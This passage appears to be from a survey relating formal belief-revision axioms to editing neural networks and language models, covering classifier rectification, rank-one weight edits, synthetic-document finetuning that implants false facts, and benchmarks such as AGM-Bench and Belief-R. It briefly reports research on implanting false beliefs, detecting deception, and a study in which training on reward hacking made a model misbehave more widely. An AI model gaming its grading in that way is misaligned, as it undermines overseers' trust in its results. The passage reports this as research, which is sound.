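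Lexicographic revision and moderate contraction cannot reproduce every sequence of training steps if each step may use only one of each. Suppose a network outputs yes only for "both", then only for "neither", and then for everything except "q alone". No starting ordering and choice of sentences can reproduce the last step, because "both" and "p alone" must return together but no longer tie in the ordering. Allowing a second contraction solves the problem, as does using the full-meet pair, so we can infer little from this limit about which networks training can produce.

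*Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (2022) constructs a revision operator that satisfies the AGM and Darwiche–Pearl axioms, and concludes that iterated belief change is Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer program can. We therefore learn little about a process by showing that it can be written as a series of such revisions.

To make a prediction, one would have to fix the translation from examples to sentences before training. One natural choice is to treat a label of 0 as information that the pattern is not the actual world, and a label of 1 as a request to readmit that world if the agent has ruled it out. Every AGM rule then gives the same sequence of beliefs for the four examples in the table, because each piece of information is compatible with what the agent believes.

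| After training on | Predicted belief set | The unit's belief set |
|---|---|---|
| neither, label 0 | p or q | contradictory |
| q alone, label 0 | p | contradictory |
| p alone, label 0 | p and q | contradictory |
| both, label 1 | p and q | p or q |

The prediction is wrong after every example. Another fixed translation might do better, but it would have to be tested in the same way, on training steps not used to choose it.

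### What the belief sets leave out

In the table, the second and third examples change all four outputs, but no output crosses the threshold, so the answers stay the same. These changes still affect later updates. If "both, label 1" came immediately after the first example, the unit would answer yes for every pattern. When it comes after the third, the unit answers yes only for the patterns in "p or q". The belief set is contradictory at both points, so it cannot explain the difference.

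An ordering could in principle record some of this information, but the one in Aravanis's proof is not derived from the weights. For every network, it starts by ranking all the worlds outside the first belief set equally.

The order of the examples matters too. If the unit starts from zero and sees the same four examples in reverse, it ends the pass outputting no for every pattern instead of yes for three. Changing its initial weights can have a similar effect. A complete account of the learned rule would have to include the weights, the learning rate and the order of the data. With these, the gradient formula already determines the result, and the belief sets only summarize it.

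Even that summary quickly becomes unmanageable, because ten inputs give 1,024 worlds and twenty give more than a million. For the network that read handwritten digits, nobody could list the belief set, let alone rank the worlds outside it.

### Axioms for correcting a trained classifier

Axioms are more constraining when they govern deliberate corrections to a trained network. For example, a Boolean classifier classifies each pattern as yes or no, and an expert may know that some of its answers are wrong.

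In *Editing Boolean Classifiers*, Schwind, Inoue and Marquis (2023) explain why AGM revision is unsuitable for editing a classifier. Only one of an agent's possible worlds can be the actual one, so ruling some out is progress. A classifier, however, can correctly accept many patterns, as when a bank lends to many kinds of customer. Suppose an expert lists two kinds of customer who should get a loan, and the classifier already accepts one of them. AGM revision would keep only the kind that is both on the list and already accepted. The bank would then refuse the other kind on the list, along with everyone else it used to accept.

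They propose four postulates for adding positive cases to a classifier. The edited classifier must accept all the new cases. If the original classifier already accepted them, it must not change. The wording of the cases must not affect the result. If editing with one batch makes the classifier accept a second batch, editing with both together must give the same result as editing with the first alone.

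Many rules satisfy these postulates. In one example, a bank's classifier approves homeowners with a high income and no debts, whether or not they have repaid an earlier loan. These are two of the sixteen possible profiles with four yes-or-no features. An expert adds two more, both with low incomes and a repaid loan. One has no debts but owns no home, and the other owns a home but has debts.

| Editing rule | Profiles approved afterwards |
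|---|---|
| accept everyone | 16 |
| accept ever more distant profiles until both new ones are covered | 14 |
| add only the new profiles | 4 |
| accept only the new profiles | 2 |

Counting differing features gives the distances in the second row. All four rules satisfy the postulates, though no bank would consider them interchangeable.

Rectification, a related operation that Coste-Marquis and Marquis introduced in 2021, changes a classifier so that it complies with an expert's rules. The changed classifier must follow the rules wherever they determine an answer, and keep the original classifier's answer wherever that answer already complies. Coste-Marquis and Marquis's *Rectifying Mono-Label Boolean Classifiers* (2022) proves that exactly one operation satisfies all the postulates for classifiers with a single yes-or-no label.

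The proof shows that the rectified classifier has only one possible answer for each pattern. If the expert's rules consistently require a yes or a no, the classifier must give that answer. If the rules require neither or contradict each other, it must keep its old answer.

In their example, also about a bank, a classifier approves customers who have a high income but have never repaid a loan, and customers who have a low income and debts. An experienced employee says that the bank should approve anyone with a low income and no debts, and refuse anyone who has not repaid a loan. Rectification changes the decision for four of the eight customer profiles, and the classifier now approves only low-income customers who have repaid a loan. The employee's two rules conflict for a low-income customer with no debts and no repaid loan, so the classifier's original refusal stands.

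With two labels, the postulates no longer determine a single update. If the expert's rules require a change in one label, the postulates permit the other to change with it, because the two may be connected, as in the server and backup problem. Even with one label, where the update is unique, rectification corrects only the cases that the expert's rules cover and does not extend the correction to similar customers. Coste-Marquis and Marquis also assume that the expert is right.

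### Learning by improvement operators

Another approach is to build the learner itself from a rule of belief change. Because training data often contain errors, the learner should not satisfy Success, which would require it to fully accept every example. Improvement operators, which Konieczny and Pino Pérez introduced in 2008, replace Success with the weaker condition that an agent comes to believe an input after receiving it enough times.

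*Iterated Belief Change as Learning* (Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) uses an operator on Spohn's ranks. Given an input α, the learner adds 1 to the rank of every ¬α-world, then, if no rank is 0, lowers all the ranks equally until the lowest is 0. To learn from a positive example, the learner applies this operator to the example's pattern, then to that pattern and its neighbours, and so on outwards. For a negative example, it instead favours patterns far from the example. The learner classifies a pattern as positive if its rank is at or below a cutoff, which it chooses to give the best balance of correct positive and correct negative classifications on the training data.

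All patterns start at rank 0. After the four server examples, "both" has rank 0, "p alone" and "q alone" have rank 2, and "neither" has rank 4. The cutoff is below 2, so the learner correctly classifies only "both" as positive. Schwind and colleagues prove that the order of the examples never affects the result, unlike in the single unit's training.

Here the rule and the starting state are fixed before the data arrive, so the learner can fail. The researchers tested it on 58 public datasets with up to 12,684 cases each, training on 90 percent of the cases and testing on the rest, ten times. In plots of the average scores, the learner clearly beat a baseline that always predicts the more common class and performed about as well as Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. It was less accurate than neural networks but had slightly better recall, the share of true positive cases that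 a classifier finds. On one dataset, about which drivers accept coupons, it barely separated the two classes.

The postulates for improvement operators did not determine this learner, because Schwind and colleagues also had to choose the operator, the measure of similarity between patterns, the score that sets the cutoff and the starting ranks. They suggest trying a distance that accounts for correlations between features, which would produce a different learner from the same data.

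## Editing a fact in a language model's weights

Suppose a country moves its capital and a company wants its language model to give the new answer. Retraining the model from scratch would cost too much, so engineers edit its weights to reflect the statement "the capital of X is now Y". They either make a targeted change to a few layers or train the model further on documents that assert the new fact.

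### A targeted change to one layer

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), treats one weight matrix W inside the model as a memory. W receives a list of numbers k, the key, and returns another list, the value Wk. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the steps of an edit:

1. Run the model on "The capital of X is" and record the key k that W receives at the last token (roughly, the last word) of the subject, X.
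2. Search for a value v that would make the model continue with Y if W returned it.
3. Add a matrix Δ to W so that W + Δ returns v for the key k.

Many matrices Δ would do this. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, state the usual criterion, which is to choose the Δ that least disturbs what W returns for a large sample of other keys. If the columns of K₀ are the sampled keys and C = K₀K₀ᵀ, the solution is

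Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where r = v − Wk.

The edit therefore changes the value that W returns for any other key x by r × (kᵀC⁻¹x)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). The fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that the edit leaves alone. It depends on how similar the model's internal activations are, not on which statements imply which. Because the model reads from left to right, every prompt that begins with X produces the same key at X, so the edit also changes the value that the model uses for questions about X's currency. The edit may barely affect a prompt that never mentions X, even if the answer depends on X's capital.

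Once an engineer has chosen the layer, the value v and the sample of keys, exactly one change of weights meets the criterion. But the criterion applies only to the numbers in a matrix and doesn't specify what should happen to the model's other beliefs.

Two later methods appear in most of the recent tests. MEMIT relaxes the third step to a compromise between fitting the new keys and fitting the old ones, and can make thousands of edits at once. AlphaEdit allows only changes that preserve the values for the sampled keys.

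### Training on synthetic documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called synthetic document finetuning. The researchers start with a several-paragraph description of a world where the new fact is true, including its background and some of its implications. A language model then proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, comes up with ideas for each type, and writes, criticises and revises the documents. The researchers train the target model to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a tag that marks the synthetic documents, the trained model tends to bring up the new fact in answer to unrelated questions.

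The description helps determine which other beliefs change with the edited fact, as a plausibility ordering does in AGM. Slocum and colleagues, for example, ask what should happen to the length of the year if gravity follows an inverse cube law. The writer of the description can answer such questions in advance, and the model then learns those answers from the documents along with the fact.

### What an edit request leaves out

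*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, by Peter Hase and four colleagues, lists twelve open problems in treating model editing as belief revision. Five concern what the edited model should believe, and most of these also arise when the update rule is specified rather than learned.

If we tell a model that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both men could be American, Canadian, or of some other nationality, and the request does not indicate which is most plausible. The right conclusion can also depend on background beliefs. For instance, how strongly a green apple supports "all ravens are black" depends on how many objects one thinks remain unobserved. As far as Hase and colleagues knew, nobody had checked a model's background beliefs before judging its response to an edit. A request such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source or supporting evidence. It does not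 specify whether someone has moved the tower or the model was wrong all along, although the KM and AGM axioms treat these cases differently.

The other two problems in this group concern extreme edits and computing time. An engineer may want to test whether a model can accept any belief, however extreme, but nobody can list everything that would follow if the moon were made of cheese. An agent that used all its computing time to make its beliefs coherent would have none left for its other goals.

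Three more problems concern tests. If a new species turns out to be a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about how much. Many test items, such as "Tom Hanks's profession is", are vague or have several right answers. Most tests also replace a true answer with a false one, but engineers mostly want to correct errors, which earlier work found harder. The remaining four problems concern whether language models have editable beliefs at all.

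### A test against exact Bayesian answers

Hase and colleagues got round the problem of unknown right answers by building an artificial world in which they could calculate them. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and linked ten kinds of fact in five pairs so that, for example, where someone studied made some occupations more likely than others. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences, including some with "and", "or", "not", "is true" and "is false". They deliberately included errors, but at least 60 percent of the statements of each fact gave the correct answer. A model with 83 million parameters, trained from scratch on this text, memorised more than 90 percent of the facts.

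The benchmark was a Bayesian model that counted the same sentences. It treated an edit request as new observations, with just enough weight to make the requested fact at least 95 percent probable. It then calculated the probability of a linked fact by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose that, after an edit, there is a 95 percent chance that someone attended a certain university, and that half the people who attended it are politicians, compared with 10 percent of other people. The probability that this person is a politician is then 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.48. This calculation has the same form as Jeffrey's rule.

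The researchers ran 5,000 test cases with a method very similar to ROME, using 40 training steps per edit. The table covers the cases where the edit should also have changed the answer about the linked fact. "Error" is the average gap between the language model's probability and the Bayesian one.

| Question | Correct before | Correct after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
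| the linked fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| the same kind of fact about another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| the linked kind of fact about another subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

In one case, the researchers edited the model to change Grace Stone Coates's university. The model should then have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not.

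The drop from 97 to 1 percent reflects the edits' failure to spread to linked facts, rather than damage to the model. Every right answer in these cases had changed, so a model that kept all its old answers about linked facts would have scored zero. AGM permits the model to keep a person's old occupation, because studying somewhere else does not logically imply a different one. If education and occupation are separate basic facts, Parikh's relevance axiom even requires this, although it is a failure by the Bayesian standard.

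Hase and colleagues also checked whether related probabilities were consistent. The model's probability for a fact and its probability for the sentence "this fact is true" differed by 0.38 on average before the edits and 0.53 afterwards. For a sentence and its negation, whose probabilities should sum to 1, the error was 0.22 before and 0.23 after, so most of that incoherence predated the edits. The checks for "and" and "or" are weaker evidence because they multiply the probabilities of the two parts, which is correct only if the parts are independent, and the axioms of probability do not require independence.

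Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. They also had to choose the Bayesian model, including which kinds of fact depend on which, so its answers are exact only given those choices.

### Success, paraphrases and Extensionality

Edited models satisfy Success almost perfectly on the usual tests, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that these tests overstate how well editing works. The tests supply the correct answer word by word as the model responds, and cut off its output at the length of that answer. When Yang and colleagues let the models answer freely and stop on their own, average success on questions the models had answered wrongly before editing fell from about 96 percent to 39 percent. Some methods failed because the model gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information.

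Edits succeed even less often when the question is paraphrased. For example, one edit in the data concerns the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the edited model is then tested with "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" The table shows ROME's success rates on Llama-3-8b for two sets of questions.

| Question set and scoring | Edited wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, usual scoring | 99.9% | 42.2% |
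| CounterFact, free answers | 87.7% | 49.1% |
| Yang and colleagues' questions, usual scoring | 98.7% | 86.5% |
| Yang and colleagues' questions, free answers | 69.1% | 57.0% |

Extensionality concerns two equivalent inputs, whereas the paraphrase test uses one input and two questions, so the gap between the columns doesn't show a violation of that axiom. To test Extensionality, researchers would have to edit two copies of the same model, using a different equivalent wording for each, and compare all their later answers. The copies would probably differ, because the key depends on the words that come before the subject.

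The paraphrase test does cast doubt on whether a model has a belief set. In AGM, both questions about Grete Stern concern a single statement, which the agent either believes or does not. A model that gives the new answer to one question and the old answer to the other doesn't clearly do either. If we count each wording as a separate statement, the model violates Closure, since the two are equivalent. If we count them as one statement, we cannot tell whether the model believes it, and so cannot tell whether the edit satisfied Success.

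### Whether the consequences follow

RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests the consequences of an edit in pretrained models. *PropMEND* (2025) divides the benchmark's questions into four types whose answers should reflect the edit and two whose answers should stay the same. The scores below are for 100 single edits and come from *SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editing method of the same name. The examples assume an edit that makes Y the capital of X, except in the fifth row.

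| Type of question | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logical by-product | Which country's capital is Y? | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| a further fact about the new answer | Who is the mayor of X's capital? | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| a route through another subject | What is the capital of the country where Ann was born? (Ann was born in X) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| another name for the subject | What is the capital of X, under its older name? | 13% | 100% | 100% |
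| other valid answers (should stay) | After an edit adds one official language, what are the others? | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| other facts about the subject (should stay) | What is X's currency? | 22% | 60% | 50% |

*ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical by-products the hardest type, but here all three methods did worse on questions that go through another subject. All three scored exactly zero on those questions, which may be partly because 100 edits produce so few of them.

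Closure applies to these cases, though less directly than one might infer from the scores. "Y is the capital of X" implies something about a mayor only when combined with a belief about who is mayor of Y, and an agent could respond to the edit by giving up that belief. A model breaks Closure only if it still gives both premises when asked and then fails to combine them, so a fair test has to check the second premise after the edit. Even then, the edit may not be the cause, because models often fail to combine unedited facts. If a belief set is what an agent is committed to believing, as Levi reads it, a model could be excused for not having drawn a conclusion, but not for continuing to assert the opposite.

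### Unrelated facts and earlier edits

Early methods changed far more than the engineer asked for. In the original tests of ROME, ordinary training on the new fact taught GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to give the requested answer every time, but the model then got nearly 90 percent of questions about neighbouring subjects wrong. Newer methods do better. AlphaEdit would protect old facts completely if engineers knew every key that mattered. But *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that they estimate the protected directions from a finite sample, so each edit still affects old facts slightly. Training on documents also has side effects. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can identify the subject.

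Parikh's axiom is the natural standard for this kind of damage. Applying it requires a list of independent facts, which test designers supply when they decide which answers should stay the same. If they list country X's currency as independent of its capital, an editing method breaks the axiom when the model knew the currency before an edit to the capital but gets it wrong afterward.

The side effects of individual edits accumulate. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 successive edits, average success was about 10 percent. Liu and colleagues report that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both fail after 2,000 successive edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, and that the model also loses general language ability. One sign of the damage is the growth of the weights. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), the size of one weight matrix in GPT-J rose from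 about 106 to 20,947 over 10,000 unprotected edits.

A model can score poorly on early edits without having forgotten them. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the earliest and latest quarters of a series of edits. With methods based on further training, the latest edits scored much higher than the earliest, which indicates forgetting. With WISE, which keeps edits in a separate memory, both quarters scored equally badly.

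Neither the AGM axioms nor the Darwiche–Pearl axioms forbid this forgetting. Most test edits contradict what the model believes, so Vacuity does not apply to them, and natural revision satisfies all of these axioms but can still lose an unrelated earlier message. Parikh's axiom and the axiom behind lexicographic revision do forbid this forgetting. No axiom of belief revision clearly applies to a model that can no longer produce coherent sentences, because that failure is not a bad revision of beliefs.

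Recent work has reduced the problem. Making 10,000 edits in a single joint calculation works well, and Liu and colleagues derive a step-by-step rule that gives the same weights, apart from rounding errors, as making all the edits so far together. They prove that the weights stay within a fixed bound under this rule. For methods that ignore earlier edits, their bound grows in proportion to the number of edits, and for methods that protect earlier edits, it grows logarithmically.

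The joint calculation does not depend on the order of the edits, so neither does the new rule. The formula therefore gives a later edit no priority over an earlier one. Suppose an engineer edits the capital to Y and, a year later, to Z, with the same key and weight both times. The least-squares target is halfway between the two values, so Success may fail. The engineer would have to find and remove the first edit, which amounts to a contraction.

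### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Asking a model for the new answer is a weak test of whether it believes it. Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it sticks to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations represent the fact the way they represent true statements. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The related tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

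| Method | Related tasks | Under challenge | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| stating the fact in the prompt | mostly uses it | often abandons it | resembles a true statement on standard tests |
| AlphaEdit | mostly fails | fails | largely fails |
| synthetic documents | mostly uses it | mostly keeps it | resembles a true statement on standard tests |

The challenges included a debate with another model and an instruction to answer from first principles because the model's training had contained something false. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning barely changed the model's belief in facts implanted by synthetic documents.

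The plausibility of the implanted fact mattered more. Models trained on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a stricter test, researchers trained a detector to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. It caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. The pattern resembles credibility-limited revision, in which an agent accepts only credible inputs, except that here nobody specified which inputs count as credible.

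*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains a model to treat any facts listed in its prompt as true. This works better than ordinary prompting, but the resulting beliefs are easier to overturn through push-back than those of 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) combines stories with practice in reasoning from the new fact, and reports only a modest loss of earlier edits over five batches.

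Synthetic documents can also affect how a model learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about their intended values before the final stage of training. Depending on the documents, two models could adopt different values from identical final training. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that implanting beliefs about reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in how it is graded) did not stop later training on reward hacking from making the model misbehave more widely. An implanted belief can therefore pass many direct tests without having the intended effect on later training.

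### Whether the norms apply to a language model

All these verdicts assume that a language model has beliefs which ought to be coherent. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that some models do and others do not. In their view, a belief is defective if it is false, unlike something merely imagined. A model trained only to predict text has no beliefs in this sense, even if it represents the world, because its states are correct whenever they help it predict the text. Its training text also contains contradictions, so there is no reason to require the model to be coherent. Further training that rewards true answers can make truth the standard of correctness for the model's states, which then ought to be coherent.

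To measure how strongly such a model believes p, Hofweber and colleagues ask it whether p is the case and compare the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing:

credence in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree)).

If the model outputs yes with probability 0.6, no with probability 0.2 and an evasive answer otherwise, its credence is 0.75. This definition does not make the credences in p and ¬p sum to 1. The requirement that they do comes from a theorem by James Joyce. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 in p and 0.6 in ¬p. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 have a lower total squared error whether p is true (0.405 against 0.45) or false (0.605 against 0.65), so a model meant to have accurate credences should not have the original pair.

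They do not extend this argument to changes of belief. An engineer makes the edit, and the model is not responding to evidence, so it is not irrational if the edit ignores Bayes' rule. Its beliefs should still be coherent after the edit. If the same reasoning is applied to AGM, an edited model would still have to satisfy Closure and Consistency, since they concern only the resulting beliefs. It would not have to satisfy Inclusion, Vacuity and the other axioms that compare beliefs before and after the edit.

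Training for truthfulness may not establish as much as this argument needs. Human raters reward what they believe to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. The model was also first trained on contradictory text, so an inconsistent answer may reflect that training rather than a failure of rationality. Hase and colleagues, who include Hofweber, describe two further possibilities. A model may simulate many different authors, so that an edit without context does not specify whose beliefs it should change. Or it may be more like a database, whose inconsistencies are the fault of the people who maintain it. They also see little reason to expect a few steps of training on one sentence to produce rational revision, since no earlier training taught the model to revise its beliefs.

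Researchers who accept that models have beliefs may still edit the wrong thing. A model can express 80 percent confidence in an album title by giving the title a probability of 0.8 or by saying with certainty that it is 80 percent sure, and an edit can change one without changing the other. Tests of implanted facts do not settle whether models have beliefs either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that deciding whether a model believes an implanted fact is essentially the same problem as deciding whether it believes anything else, and that the model may be playing a role in both cases.

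The sceptic has a strong case against calling an edited model irrational, but a weaker one against using the axioms to judge editing methods, as Hase and colleagues do with their Bayesian standard. An engineer can require that an edit to X's capital carry over to paraphrases and leave answers about X's currency unchanged, and can test whether a method achieves this, without deciding whether the model believes anything.

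## Language models tested against the axioms in context

A new message in a conversation may change a language model's answers because it adds to the prompt, but the model's weights stay the same. Researchers test this kind of belief change by writing the starting beliefs into the prompt and checking which answers change after a new message.

### From an axiom to a test item

A test item has four parts: premises that stand for the agent's belief set, an input, a question about what holds after the input, and a correct answer. In the items below, the model can answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".

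| Axiom | Premises | Messages | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The server is up. The backup is current. | The server is down. | Is the server up? | no |
| Inclusion | If the network is down, the server is down. The backup is current. | The server is down. | Is the network down? | cannot tell |
| C2 (Darwiche–Pearl) | The server is up. The backup is current. | The server is down and the backup is out of date. Then: the server is up after all. | Is the backup current? | yes |

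The Success item tests only whether the model accepts the message. In the Inclusion item, the message is compatible with the premises, so the model may add only what follows from the two together. A network failure would explain the server failure, but the text doesn't imply one, so a model that answers "yes" has added an unsupported belief.

In the third item, the second message contradicts the first, so C2 requires the model to answer as if it had received only the second. That message repeats a premise, so the backup should still be current. Other Darwiche–Pearl items need two conversations, one with both messages and one with only the later message, because the axioms often require the two final answers to match without determining what they are.

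The share of correct answers is not a sufficient score, because a model could get every Inclusion item of this kind right by always answering "cannot tell". *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) therefore measures different errors separately. In each test, a model answers a question about a set of premises, then answers it again after one small edit to them. Inertia is the share of cases in which the model keeps a correct first answer that the edit has made wrong. Over-flipping is the share in which it abandons a correct answer after an irrelevant edit.

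| Model | Correct before the edit | Correct after | Inertia | Over-flipping | "Uncertain" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% | 35% |

The smallest model improved only because "uncertain" was the right answer in 40 percent of the edited cases. Qwen3-1.7B was always right when the new premise supported the statement, and always wrong when an edit removed the support or introduced a defeating fact. These are small models, and Dhanda tested each on only 20 or 30 cases. However, Dhanda gave each model the full edited list of premises, so the model did not have to choose which belief to give up, and no plausibility ordering could justify a failure to update.

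### The results of AGM-Bench

*AGM-Bench*, which appears on the website of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tests the axioms more directly. It evaluates seven frontier models on 2,400 synthetic scenarios of controlled logical complexity. For a single revision, it tests Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and a condition it calls Preservation. It also tests the Darwiche–Pearl axioms for repeated revision.

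All seven models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation, which the benchmark describes as the stability of unrelated beliefs. Over several revisions, the models kept information that a later message had retracted and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not logically affect. Models trained to reason before answering did better than standard chat models on a single revision, but their performance declined faster over several revisions.

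The abstract reports a pattern of results but gives no percentages, so readers can't compare how serious the failures are. The two models it names, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Which answers AGM settles

If a test item's input is compatible with its premises, every AGM rule gives the same new belief set, so AGM determines one correct answer to every question. If the input contradicts the premises, AGM determines the answers only to questions that the input itself answers.

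On every other question, each of the three possible answers follows from some plausibility ordering, as in the server case. After the message that the server is down, a tester can therefore mark the model's answer about the server right or wrong, but "yes", "no" and "cannot tell" are all acceptable answers about the backup.

This affects how we should read AGM-Bench's results for Inclusion, which the paper describes as minimal change. Inclusion limits what an agent adds but not what it gives up, and an agent cannot violate it when the input contradicts its beliefs. Even full-meet revision satisfies Inclusion, so a model that gives up too much is violating some other norm.

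Preservation is usually another name for Vacuity, as in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025). AGM-Bench lists the two separately and uses "Preservation" for the protection of unrelated beliefs. That condition is closer to Parikh's relevance axiom, and AGM does not require it when the input contradicts the agent's beliefs. It is sensible for an assistant, but someone has to decide which beliefs are unrelated. The writer of a synthetic scenario can do this by treating each premise as an independent fact. A model that reads the same premises as connected, as Bob did with the steel subsidy and Ms. Smith's vote, would lose marks without violating AGM.

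The Darwiche–Pearl axioms do not guarantee that unrelated beliefs survive a revision. Natural revision satisfies all of them and can still lose an unrelated message, as it did with the news about payroll, so such a loss is not evidence that a model has violated the axioms. In the item above, C2 even conflicts with protecting unrelated beliefs, so no model could get full marks if a benchmark scored the item on both.

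A tester could check AGM's two supplementary axioms by comparing a model's answers to different inputs. These axioms are not among the six that AGM-Bench lists for single revisions, but testing them adds no norm beyond AGM. Suppose the premises are that the server is up and the backup is current. The tester gives the model each of the seven inputs that contradict these premises, each in a separate conversation. AGM's first six axioms allow 189 combinations of responses, but only 13 fit a plausibility ordering, which is what the model must do to pass. A model that chose among the 189 at random would pass about 7 percent of the time. If the model passed, the tester could also identify which of the 13 orderings it was using.

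### Uncertainty and background knowledge

A model that treats its beliefs as merely probable has a good reason to violate Vacuity, as in Lin and Kelly's examples, but this does not excuse violations of Inclusion. Suppose an agent believes whatever has a probability of at least t, and changes its probabilities by conditioning. If it believes β after learning α, then P(β | α) is at least t. Its earlier probability for "if α then β" was

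P(α → β) = 1 − P(α)(1 − P(β | α)),

which is never lower than P(β | α). The agent therefore already believed "if α then β", and β follows from this and α, as Inclusion requires.

Background knowledge is a better reason to doubt that a model has violated Inclusion. A model trained on many documents about computers may already believe that a server failure usually means network trouble. If it answers "yes" to the Inclusion item, it has used a belief that the tester left out of the premises. To count the answer as a violation, the tester has to assume that the premises are everything the model believes about the case. Invented names and facts make this assumption safer, and so does an instruction to use only the premises. But the instruction also means that the test measures how well the model sets its own beliefs aside.

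### Belief-R and human answers

*Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier dataset, Belief-R, with an answer key based on human judgments. The dataset builds on the suppression task, which the psychologist Ruth Byrne used in 1989 to study when people withdraw a conclusion.

In one example, the model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads one of two further premises. Most people withdraw the conclusion when told that she will study late if the library stays open, because the library might close. Most keep it if the added premise is that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, because textbooks are another reason to study.

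Wilie and colleagues used GPT-4 models to write such premises from a database of everyday causes and effects. Five people judged each problem, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. This left 1,074 questions where the model should withdraw its conclusion and 670 where it should keep it. They tested about 30 models and averaged each model's accuracy on the two groups.

The best models averaged only about 50 percent across the two groups of cases. A model that always kept its conclusion would also score 50, with 100 percent on one group and zero on the other, as would a model that always answered that the woman may or may not study late. Among the models that sometimes withdrew a conclusion, those that were better at withdrawing conclusions were typically worse at keeping them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

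AGM implies different answers from Belief-R's. Let p be that she has an essay, q that she will study late, and r that the library stays open. The agent believes p and "if p then q", and therefore q. The new premise, "if r then q", already follows from q, so an AGM agent changes nothing. If the premise is instead read as meaning that she will study late only if the library stays open, it is still compatible with the agent's beliefs, so Vacuity requires the agent to keep q and conclude that the library will stay open. On either reading, a model that never withdraws its conclusion follows AGM, although it scores zero on the first group in Belief-R.

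Camargo says that real-life counterexamples to the AGM postulates only show irrational revisions, which would make the human answers in Belief-R mistaken. Bonanno's shellfish case suggests they are not mistaken, since there too a message compatible with existing beliefs casts doubt on an earlier conditional. Belief-R's answers are more useful for an assistant, because people often say "if" when they mean "usually, if nothing prevents it". But a low score on Belief-R shows that a model does not interpret conditionals as people do, and AGM does not require it to.

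### The martingale test

For Bayesian agents, researchers can run a test that does not need a particular answer key. Suppose a model reads the results of n coin tosses and predicts the next one. It then generates some further tosses itself, adds them to the prompt, and predicts again. The generated tosses contain no new evidence about the coin, so the average prediction over many such runs should not change. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, write this condition, called the martingale property, as

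p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k > 0.

Zᵢ is the i-th observation. The formula means that, given the same n observations, the next toss and every later toss must have the same probability of landing heads.

The ideal observer from the earlier coin test satisfies this condition. After one head in two tosses, its prediction of 0.5 rises to 0.6 if the next toss is a head and falls to 0.4 if it is a tail. It considers the two outcomes equally likely, so its average prediction after the toss is still 0.5. An agent that moved to 0.6 after a head but only to 0.45 after a tail would expect, before seeing the toss, that its prediction would rise to 0.525 on average.

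Every Bayesian agent that treats the order of the tosses as irrelevant satisfies the property, whatever its prior. A model that violates the property therefore cannot be such an agent, whereas a wrong numerical prediction might only reflect an unusual prior. Passing the test proves less, because an agent that always predicted 0.5 would also pass.

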